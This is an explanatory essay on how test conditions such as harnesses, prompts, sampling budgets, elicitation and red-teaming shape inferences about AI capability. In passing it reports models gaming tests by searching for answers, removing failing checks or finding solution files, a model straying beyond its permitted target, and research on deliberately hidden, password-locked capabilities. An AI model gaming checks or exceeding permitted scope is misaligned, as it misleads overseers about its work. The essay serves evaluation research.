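# Inferring what an AI model can do from tests run under atypical conditions

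## Models, tests and the conditions they are run under

People find out what an AI model can do mainly by giving it tasks, grading what it produces and treating the grades as evidence of ability. Much of this testing happens under conditions that ordinary users never encounter. Testers write unusual prompts, put special software around the model, let it try a task many times, train it further, or switch off the filters that block dangerous answers. The score alone is not enough to determine whether a result obtained this way shows what the model can do.

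Two results from September 2026 show how hard it can be to tell which test score reflects what a model can do. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reported how OpenAI's newest model had done on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test on the same day. The main difference between the two results was the harness, the software that sits between the model and the games.

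GPT-6 Astra is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more of it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely each possible next token is. The test conditions are everything about a test other than the weights and the task. They are atypical when they differ from ordinary use or from the standard way of running the test.

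Both of ARC Prize's figures measure performance, which is what the model did in a given test under that test's conditions. Capability is what the model can do, and nobody observes it directly. Propensity is how often a model does something when it is free to do otherwise. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a measurement of propensity. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they strayed beyond the target they had permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result measures its propensity and is not evidence that it would be unable to stray.

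### One item, from task to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method, so that different models can take the same test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes an invented example of a coding benchmark task. The model has to fix a login check that users can bypass by leaving the password field empty.

The **task** is the problem together with its criteria for success. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line jobs: a written instruction, an isolated computing environment with the necessary files, a set of automatic checks, and a reference solution that shows one valid way to do the job. Testers normally run every task, but sometimes they can't. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is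 hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested two of its 2025 models, because of infrastructure trouble.

A template turns the task into the **prompt**, the text that the model receives. Templates vary even for the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked at four public programs that administer GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. No two put the same wording around the questions, though two came close. Normal prompts also change over time. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert recalls that testers used to put several worked examples before each question because early models could only continue a pattern. He says this is now very rare for models that have learned to answer questions directly. For the login item, an atypical prompt might lay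 out a plan of work or name the file that contains the fault.

The **harness** passes the prompt to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and returns the results to the model. If the output is a request to view the login code, the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the next prompt. The loop continues until the model outputs a signal that the job is finished or the budget runs out. A model working in such a loop is called an agent, and Anthropic points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. Many engineers call the harness a scaffold, and some also use "harness" for the separate program that hands out tasks and collects grades. Tests typically use the harness that comes with the benchmark or a commercial product such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A harness built by hand for one task would be atypical.

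The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, which is called **sampling**. At a temperature setting near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and higher settings give more varied answers. The default temperatures in the four GPQA programs ranged from 0 to 1. The tester also sets the number of attempts and a token limit, which caps the length of an answer. A Terminal-Bench experiment in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used a temperature of 1.0, a limit of 65,536 tokens per request, five hours per attempt and three attempts per task. Two hundred attempts would be atypical, and so would a token limit that cuts the model off in the middle of its reasoning, which sometimes happens by accident. Epoch AI found that the open model gpt-oss 120B needs a limit above 32,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, and some of the companies that host it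 allow less.

**Tools** are functions that the model can call through the harness. Anthropic's example lists three, for reading a file, editing a file and running the tests. Without the tool for running the tests, the model has to write its repair without being able to test it. With open internet access, it might find a repair that someone has already published.

**Safeguards** are a model's refusal training and the filters around the model that block harmful requests or answers. Ordinary users always encounter them, so a test without them is atypical. Testers can disable the filters, but refusal training is part of the model's weights, so testers need another version of the model to avoid it. This is usually a helpful-only model, which has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Safeguards can affect tests of harmless tasks too. A request about bypassing a login check could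 look like an attack, and if the model refuses it, the test records a failure.

The **grader** decides whether an attempt succeeded. For the login item, two small programs can check that the repaired code rejects an empty password and a missing one. Free-form answers are harder to mark by program. *Inspect*, a widely used testing package from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a sample question about where Hannah will look for a sweater. The target answer is "pantry", but a model may well give that word within a paragraph of explanation, so the example uses a second language model, called a judge model, to mark the answer. Grading would be atypical if it gave partial credit where the standard test has only pass and fail, or if it used a judge model whose marks nobody has compared with human ones.

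Finally, the tester chooses how to calculate the **score**. Suppose the model fails the login item, then passes, then fails again. Averaging the attempts gives it a third of a point. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so with k = 3 the item counts as solved. The tester then combines the results for all the items. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports a score of 58.33% for GPT-5.5, which solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks in the benchmark's unmodified harness. Lambert concludes that a score is a property of this entire system, in which the model is one component.

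### Elicitation, further training and red-team tests

Some atypical conditions are accidental, but others are created on purpose to get the best performance a model can give, which is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual methods: prompting the model to split a task into parts, giving it tools, generating many candidate answers and keeping the best, using an agent harness, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's performance in a test and the best it could have achieved. Any estimate of the gap is partly a guess, because nobody knows what that best would have been.

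Elicitation can also inflate a result. A tester who tries forty prompts on the same twenty questions and reports only the best score has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, counts this among the most common and most consequential mistakes in the field (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). As a rule of thumb, it recommends exploring with two to five items, tuning the set-up on 70–80% of the full set, and holding back the remaining 20–30% until the final run.

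Unlike the methods described so far, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's weights. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a few thousand repaired programs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers use both to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. Testers can also use them to see whether a little extra training brings out a skill that no prompt could. But extra training can also teach the model a new skill, in which case its success is little evidence of what the original model could do.

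In a red-team test, people or programs try to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, on a programme of the US standards agency NIST, lists red-teaming alongside model testing and field testing. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, and field testing has people use it in realistic settings. A red-team test can combine atypical conditions such as a staged scenario, disabled filters and hundreds of attempts. Its result may be evidence about the model's capability, its propensity, or only how well the safeguards work.

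### Three inferences

If the model repaired the login check, it seems to follow that it can repair faults of that kind. Government institutes rely on this inference when they warn of a dangerous skill, and developers rely on it when they announce a useful one. But a pass can have other causes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions models that search for benchmark answers online, remove the checks they are failing, or find solution files left behind in the test environment. The training data may also have included the test questions or answers, a problem known as contamination. Even when a model passes without such help, the result applies first to the conditions of the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe how the capability was elicited is really a claim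 about a testing configuration.

Release decisions depend more on inferring inability from failure than on inferring ability from success. A developer makes the first inference when it releases a model because the model failed every test of some dangerous skill. This inference is also harder to support, since one clean success can establish that a model is able to do something, while a failure leaves open whether it would succeed under conditions nobody tried. Some failures are caused by flaws in the test. Anthropic describes one found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, where a competent agent can fail if the task doesn't specify where to save a script and the grader checks only one location.

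Researchers who compare models want to hold test conditions steady, which conflicts with eliciting each model's best performance. Epoch AI, for instance, runs its own benchmarks with each model's default temperature and an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). This makes the ranking fair, but it gives weaker evidence that a model can't do a task, because a model that fails with an unsuitable prompt might succeed with a better one.

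The final inference is that a model that did well on a benchmark will also do well at work. Policymakers and corporate buyers mostly care about this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes what AI systems can do so that governments can decide when to act, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement among the decisions that test results inform. The inference takes several steps. The first is from accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions to accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and NIST warns that the two can differ, as ExecutiveGov reports. Predicting performance at work takes a further step, because real work has its own documents, users and supervision.

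*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an inference from test results can fail even when each step is sound. Its example combines a developer's score on questions supplied with the relevant text and a firm's own study of memos that staff review before use. The firm's study may justify using the model for one type of request, with mandatory review, but count against using it for another. Both results can be good evidence, but neither shows what happens when the system that fetches the documents changes.

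## What it means for a model to be able to do something

Anyone who infers an ability from a test score assumes some idea of what it means to have that ability. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines, starting with examples from human speech. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another, because following it takes more working memory than people have. But someone who speaks only English and fails to understand a Mandarin sentence lacks the knowledge. A listener may look equally baffled by the nested sentence and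 the Mandarin one, so we can't tell the cause from the failure alone.

Psychologists learn more by removing a suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they have poor motor control. Firestone describes experiments that didn't require motor control, in which infants watched puppet shows where some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, apparently surprised. The same method can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone concludes only that "we might feel safer" in saying that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

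Language models face some obstacles of their own in showing what they can do. A model may receive the word "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether such models have minds, compares failing a question about the letters to a limit of perception and draws no strong conclusion about the model's reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, mentions a model that can't answer in the format a test requires but gives the right completion a higher probability than the wrong ones.

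Competence is roughly what AI testers mean by capability, though their definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it can perform them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as an unobserved property that explains and predicts success across tasks. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) instead defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, which makes it observable. The problem is that capability then changes whenever the protocol does. GPT-6 Astra would have had two capabilities at the ARC-AGI-3 games on the same day, one for each harness, and it would make no sense to ask which score came closer to what the model can do.

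### From a single question to a definition

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give the most detailed account of capability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Evaluation researchers have begun to use it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites them for the point that a model can fail at something it is able to do.

Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, a tester has to choose some vases and decide what counts as a correct verdict. The choice of vases matters because Yuan dynasty vases would be evidence about Kevin's skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two are alike. A naive test of a model has four steps. The tester picks one question that calls for the ability, fixes one set of test conditions, runs the question through the model,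 and concludes that the model has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails.

Harding and Sharadin find three faults in this procedure and derive a requirement for a better one from each. The first requirement is **reliability**. Kevin might guess right about one vase. Similarly, they imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any answer a language model has ever given, but it has almost no abilities. The more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. The reliability required depends on the ability, since even one situation in which a model produces hate speech may be a concern.

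An account of what a model can do must also distinguish **competence from performance**. A person doesn't lose a skill when someone dims the lights, even if they perform worse. Likewise, adding worked examples to a prompt, changing the sampling method or splitting text into tokens differently can raise a model's score without changing its weights.

These two requirements lead to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which they believe most practitioners hold without stating it. On this view, a model can do X if and only if it reliably does X under at least one set of test conditions. Kevin's failures in a dark room no longer count against him if he does well in a bright one.

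Harding and Sharadin add **non-coincidence** because the orthodox analysis still gets some cases wrong. Kevin may have seen these vases before, with their labels, and remembered them. Or he may be sorting them by wear, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the most worn. Either way, he scores perfectly without any skill at spotting forgeries. They point to BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Much of its success came from three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, its performance dropped.

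To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin adapt an idea from a century of philosophy on human abilities, that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X when, under some test conditions, this reliably holds: if being directed at X best explains the model's output, then the output succeeds at X. They describe a model whose output is best explained this way as "trying" to do X, a shorthand that implies nothing about will or intention.

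### Testing whether an output is an attempt

A good explanation predicts what would happen if things were different, so Harding and Sharadin test whether an output is an attempt at X by changing the input. The output counts as an attempt if it changes when the tester changes something that matters to X and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not, because only the first change affects the sum.

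Given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the model again answers 57, the correct sum. But if the tester changes 23 to 24, a model that is following the instruction will still answer 57, so the output fails the first part of the test. If the model is repeating the number in the instruction rather than adding, its answer should change when the instruction names another number and stay the same when "output" becomes "say".

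In another version, the prompt tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to produce 57. This output will probably pass the first part, because a new random number usually differs from the old one. It should fail the second, because replacing "+" with "plus" will usually change the answer too. But a model that chose evenly among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 would repeat 57 one time in eleven, so a tester would need several rewordings to be confident. The same is true for any model that samples its answers.

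An output can pass both parts and still be wrong. A model that says 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, however the questions are worded, is attempting addition and failing at it. Such failures count against the ability. Refusals and answers to some other question don't, as the full protocol makes clear:

1. Decide what will count as doing X, and generate many questions that call for it.
2. Choose several sets of test conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each of them.
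3. Run every question through the model and record the output.
4. Use a test fixed in advance, such as the one above, to check whether each output was an attempt at X, and discard those that weren't.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under some set of conditions, conclude that it can do X. If there is no such set, conclude that it can't.

Step 4 can leave very few attempts to judge. If a model attempts only three questions out of two hundred and gets all three right, its perfect success rate is weak evidence. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims based on such a narrow range. The protocol also can't fully support the second half of step 5, because a tester who has tried several sets of conditions hasn't shown that no others would work.

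The conditional helps explain what different interventions change. Worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Harding and Sharadin think training a model to be harmless mostly reduces attempts and leaves the underlying ability in place. They admit that an extreme case is a problem for the conditional. If training worked so well that no prompt could produce an attempt at hate speech, most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One repair is to require that some action practically available to the model, meaning one it is reasonably likely to take, would typically amount to doing X.

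*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) applies the rewording idea on a large scale. A program invents a queue of people, describes it with statements about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version of each question reverses some of the statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them, without changing the answer. With 1,024 people in the queue, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the questions correctly in their original wording. Among pairs where it gave valid answers to both versions, it got both right in only 56.8% and exactly one right in 32.7%. Guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so the model did better than chance, but its accuracy on one wording overstated its reliability.

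Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it answers correctly across all sizes and wordings, so they treat every such failure as showing a lack of competence. By that standard, people who get lost in long nested sentences would lack competence in their own language. A queue of 1,024 people also makes heavy demands on the model's ability to handle long inputs, and Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their results don't isolate a limit on reasoning. Another of their experiments suggests that test conditions can account for much of a failure. Across queues of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the original questions correctly with its reasoning turned off and 99.9% with it at the highest setting. In a separate set of questions about 2,048 people, the model at the highest setting still answered 94.0% correctly in the original wording but only 65.0% in the reworded version.

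### Prompts that supply the answer

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition of capability for experiments in which the researchers deliberately hid abilities inside models. Under this definition, a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. If the test is translating single French words into English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

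This definition is close to the orthodox analysis with a restriction on prompts. It makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because an effective prompt may exist that nobody has found. If one exists but a developer or auditor doesn't know it, Greenblatt and colleagues call the capability hidden from that party. Their definition also excludes abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, which matter when outsiders can train the model.

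Greenblatt and colleagues judge the prompt, whereas Harding and Sharadin judge the output, and each approach catches mistakes that the other can miss. Suppose a model turns "chien" into "dog" with the dictionary in its prompt. Its answer changes with the French word but not with the wording of the request, so it looks like an attempt at translation. Harding and Sharadin say that their conditional rules out prompts that let a model repeat what it has been given, but here the tester has to think of deleting the entry for "chien" and checking whether the model still answers "dog". Judging the prompt can miss memorised test answers, because the prompt may be reasonable and only new questions would expose the problem.

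Many prompts fall somewhere between the translator instruction and the dictionary. A tester might include three sample translations, a page on French verb endings, or a glossary of the ten hardest words in the test. The glossary supplies ten answers, while the samples may only show the model what the task is. A tester can check whether the help improves answers to questions it doesn't cover. Even when a prompt states the relevant rule in full, the model may still have to do most of the reasoning. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with invented direction words and explained in the prompt how the two were related, accuracy on the reworded questions was 54.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

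For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model or the prompt supplies the knowledge. A company that puts a dictionary into every prompt has a system that can translate French words, whether or not the model could do so alone. Harding and Sharadin therefore allow for claims about what a model can do in a particular deployment, where the tester varies only what users could vary.

### Whether the harness belongs to the model

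A claim about what a model can do must also specify what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that its weights and architecture compute, so even the tokenizer and the sampling procedure count as test conditions. They regard this boundary as largely a convention. A part of the set-up that stays fixed in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model, and a harness that chains many model calls in complicated ways may be better treated as a new model.

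Van Duijn and colleagues note that an agent can have an ability that its model lacks by itself. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, added reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. They compare a harness that stores notes to a notebook that a person reliably consults, which some philosophers count as part of the person's thinking.

The boundary between model and system matters for safeguards. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The system of model and filter can't produce such an output, but the model keeps its general ability, much as a vase wrapped in padding remains breakable. Someone who stole the weights would get the ability without the filter. Evaluators who report that "the system" failed a test for a dangerous ability therefore also need to report whether the filter was on.

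### What behaviour leaves open

Harding and Sharadin concede that outputs can't distinguish two processes that give the same outputs under all conditions. Jiang and Zhai's queue questions include a small example. Each question is about the two people at the ends of the queue, so one statement that puts either of them in front of or behind a neighbour is enough to answer it. A model that uses this shortcut doesn't have to work out the order of the others. The shortcut always gives the right answer, so rewording these questions can't expose it.

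Harding and Sharadin would not necessarily count that against the model. They think that if a rule of thumb gave the right verdict on every vase, it would be fair to say Kevin could detect forgeries by using it. The problem is treating success on the queue questions as evidence that the model can follow a long chain of reasoning. Questions about two people in the middle would test that better.

Their behavioural test has other limits. Its second part cannot be applied to very specific abilities, or to some that depend on meaning, such as translation, because any change to the input may be relevant. It is also unclear how far a tester must reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping. In such cases they recommend examining the model's internal computation. Research of that kind, cited by van Duijn and colleagues, suggests that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics",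 many local patterns that each cover a narrow range of numbers, rather than a general algorithm. Such a model might pass any reasonable test of adding two-digit numbers, but this would be much weaker evidence that it could add twenty-digit numbers than the same success by a person who had learned to carry.

### Does a success set a lower bound?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, state a common view in AI safety. They write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a system has the capability, so tests set a lower bound on what it can do. Failures set no upper bound, because the system might succeed with a new harness or further training.

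The part about failures fits the orthodox and conditional analyses, which require only that suitable conditions exist, not that anyone has found them. (Further training is a separate matter, since Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new one.)

The part about successes is too strong. A model that answers 57 because the prompt told it to has completed the item, but this doesn't establish whether it can add. Denying that a model can do what it has just done may seem odd, which Harding and Sharadin attribute to an ambiguity in "can". In one sense, the model could produce the correct sum in those circumstances. Evaluators are interested in another sense, in which the model can add only if it has a general ability that would show up again with other numbers.

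A success proves a lower bound on ability, but the tester has to work out which ability. If the task was to break into a particular computer and the model did, then it was able to do so under those conditions, whatever method it used. That may be all a security team needs to know. If the task was one of fifty exercises meant to represent hacking skill, the tester also has to rule out luck, leaked solutions and other routes to the right answer that wouldn't work elsewhere. Barnett and Thiergart also caution that real tasks don't come from standard test sets, and that models could perform considerably better on them.

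### How much a result should change one's mind

Since neither successes nor failures are conclusive, it helps to ask how strongly each one counts. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of three numbers: the probability *p* that the model is capable, as judged before the test, the chance *a* that a capable model would succeed, and the chance *b* that an incapable one would. After a success, the probability that the model is capable is

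*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

After a failure, 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* replace *a* and *b*. Suppose a tester starts undecided, with *p* = 0.5, and thinks a capable model would succeed 80% of the time and an incapable one 5% of the time. A success raises the probability that the model is capable to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.025), or 0.94. A failure lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.475), or 0.17. The table compares this clean test with two flawed ones, one in which the set-up hinders a capable model and another in which leaked answers help an incapable one.

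| Test | Chance of success if capable | Chance of success if not | Probability capable after a success | Probability capable after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Obstructive set-up | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Leaked answers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

A failure under the obstructive set-up lowers the tester's probability that the model is capable only from 0.50 to 0.49, because nearly every model fails this test. A success with leaked answers raises it only to 0.57, because an incapable model would probably have succeeded too. The size of the change depends on how likely the observed result is if the model is capable, relative to how likely it is if the model is not. This ratio is 16 to 1 for a success on the clean test and 4 to 3 for a success with leaked answers.

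The starting probability also matters. If the model is small and old, and the tester gives it a 1% chance of having the skill, one success on the clean test raises that chance to only 14%. A lucky guess or an undetected flaw in the test is still the more likely explanation.

Testers rarely know for certain whether answers have leaked, but they can include the probability of a leak in the calculation. With a 20% chance of a leak, the chance that an incapable model succeeds becomes 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.16, and the probability that a model has the ability after a success is 0.83 instead of 0.94. Writing a fresh version of the question, on which the leaked answer would be wrong, can bring an incapable model's chance of success back down towards 0.05. Harding and Sharadin's changes to the input also lower the chance that a model without the ability would pass. Removing an obstacle, as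 the psychologists did with the puppet shows, raises the chance that a model with the ability would pass, which makes a failure more informative.

Most abilities come in degrees, so dividing models into capable and incapable is a simplification. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses Bayesian methods to estimate each system's level on eight cognitive dimensions, with a 95% interval around every estimate. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall levels. Language was among the strongest dimensions across the systems, and planning actions was among the weakest. These intervals let a tester show how uncertain a result is, but their accuracy depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. If the statistical model makes no allowance for leaked answers or a test harness that hinders the AI, more test questions will narrow the interval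 around the wrong value.

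## How prompts, harnesses and budgets change a score

Rewording a prompt now has little effect on the total score of a simple benchmark. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about twelve questions. Scores varied by a comparable amount when Epoch kept the implementation the same, so it doesn't consider the differences statistically significant.

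### The same question in other words

A model's average score can stay steady even when many of its individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase 2,781 questions from two factual benchmarks (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K and MATH-500). They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning. They then gave every version to 13 models with random sampling turned off, so that only the wording could change the answer.

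One study measured each model's accuracy in several ways. It defined a model's maximum capability as the share of questions the model got right in at least one wording, and its reliable capability as the share it got right in every wording. The reliability gap is the difference between the two.

GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording and 51.0% on average across all wordings. But its grade changed with the wording on 30.8% of the questions. Its reliability gap on this benchmark can't exceed 30.8 points, because a question adds to the gap only if the model gets it right in one wording and wrong in another. Across all the models and benchmarks, the share of questions with conflicting results reached 47%.

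Some of these conflicts involve questions the model didn't attempt, which the factual benchmarks grade separately from right and wrong answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's grade for the original wording differed from its most common grade across wordings on 21.8% of the questions. But it got only 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% right by the most common grade, so at most 15.9% of the questions can have changed to or from a right answer. At least 5.9% must have changed between a wrong answer and no answer.

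Faulty paraphrases may account for some of the instability. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If 4% of paraphrases are faulty, a question with five paraphrases has an 18% chance of having at least one faulty one. On GSM8K, all 13 models had an average accuracy across wordings that was 3.3 to 6.4 points below their accuracy on the original wording. Either faulty paraphrases or memorisation of the original questions could cause such a uniform drop. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged.

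The share of questions a model gets right in every wording measures the reliability that Harding and Sharadin require for an ability. The share it gets right in at least one wording is closer to Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, under which one reasonable prompt is enough. Faghih and colleagues describe this second figure as an approximate upper bound on what the model knows, but a further paraphrase might succeed where all the others failed. The figure also rises with the number of wordings tried, partly because each one is another chance for a lucky answer. Models could often recover from a failure on a single wording, since having them paraphrase the question for themselves improved their performance. The newest of the 13 models date from 2025, so the study doesn't show how much current models' answers change with wording.

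### Tools, interfaces and hosts

When a model works as an agent, the choice of harness affects its score much more than the wording of a question does. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software projects, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points, or 75 of the benchmark's 500 problems, for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports scores from roughly 55% to 72% across the two models and three harnesses.

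One reason harnesses change scores is that they provide different tools. If a harness has a command for replacing one line of a file, the model can make a small repair directly. Without that command, it may have to rewrite the whole file and risk introducing a new fault. Epoch finds that harnesses matter most for weaker models, perhaps because a stronger model can work around a missing tool.

Epoch recommends choosing the harness to suit the purpose of the test. A standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, but finding out what the best models can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. Adapting the harness to each model can raise scores further, but the tester may end up fitting the harness to the benchmark.

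The interface (API) through which a harness reaches the model can also change the score. According to Epoch, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API. MiniMax, another developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own API and the standard one on tau-bench, where a second language model plays the user.

Many companies host open models, and some serve them better than others. Epoch ran GPQA-Diamond on the same open models through different hosts and averaged four runs for each. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through Together and through Fireworks' own API, but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder. Some hosts rejected requests because they had received too many, and others returned empty or truncated answers. When Epoch reached gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary service, the reasoning setting never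 reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels.

In this experiment, Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them as wrong answers, whereas it normally clears such errors before publishing a score. The low figures therefore partly measure how often a host failed to deliver an answer. Newer models had more of these problems than established ones. This is a problem for independent testers, who want to evaluate models as soon as they are released.

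### What two harnesses kept between moves

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. These scores measure efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring rule at the benchmark's launch. For each level, the scorer divides the human's action count by the model's and squares the result, capping it at 1, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human earns a quarter of the credit. A score of 62.7% could mean the model finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human, or that it matched the human on some levels and failed others.

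The harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it condenses earlier material (called compaction).

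Suppose the model works out on its twelfth move that red tiles reset the board. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning available on the thirteenth move, but with the Standard harness it is lost unless the model wrote it down. Rediscovering the rule takes more actions, which sharply lowers the score under the squared formula.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives the score and cost of each run on the Semi-Private set, a collection of games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

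| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

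The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the harness made a difference of 36 points at max and 80 at low, so the Provider Adapter does not add a fixed number of points. Above the low setting, extra reasoning seems to have made up for some of the lost memory, but never all of it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at max in the Standard harness by 34 points.

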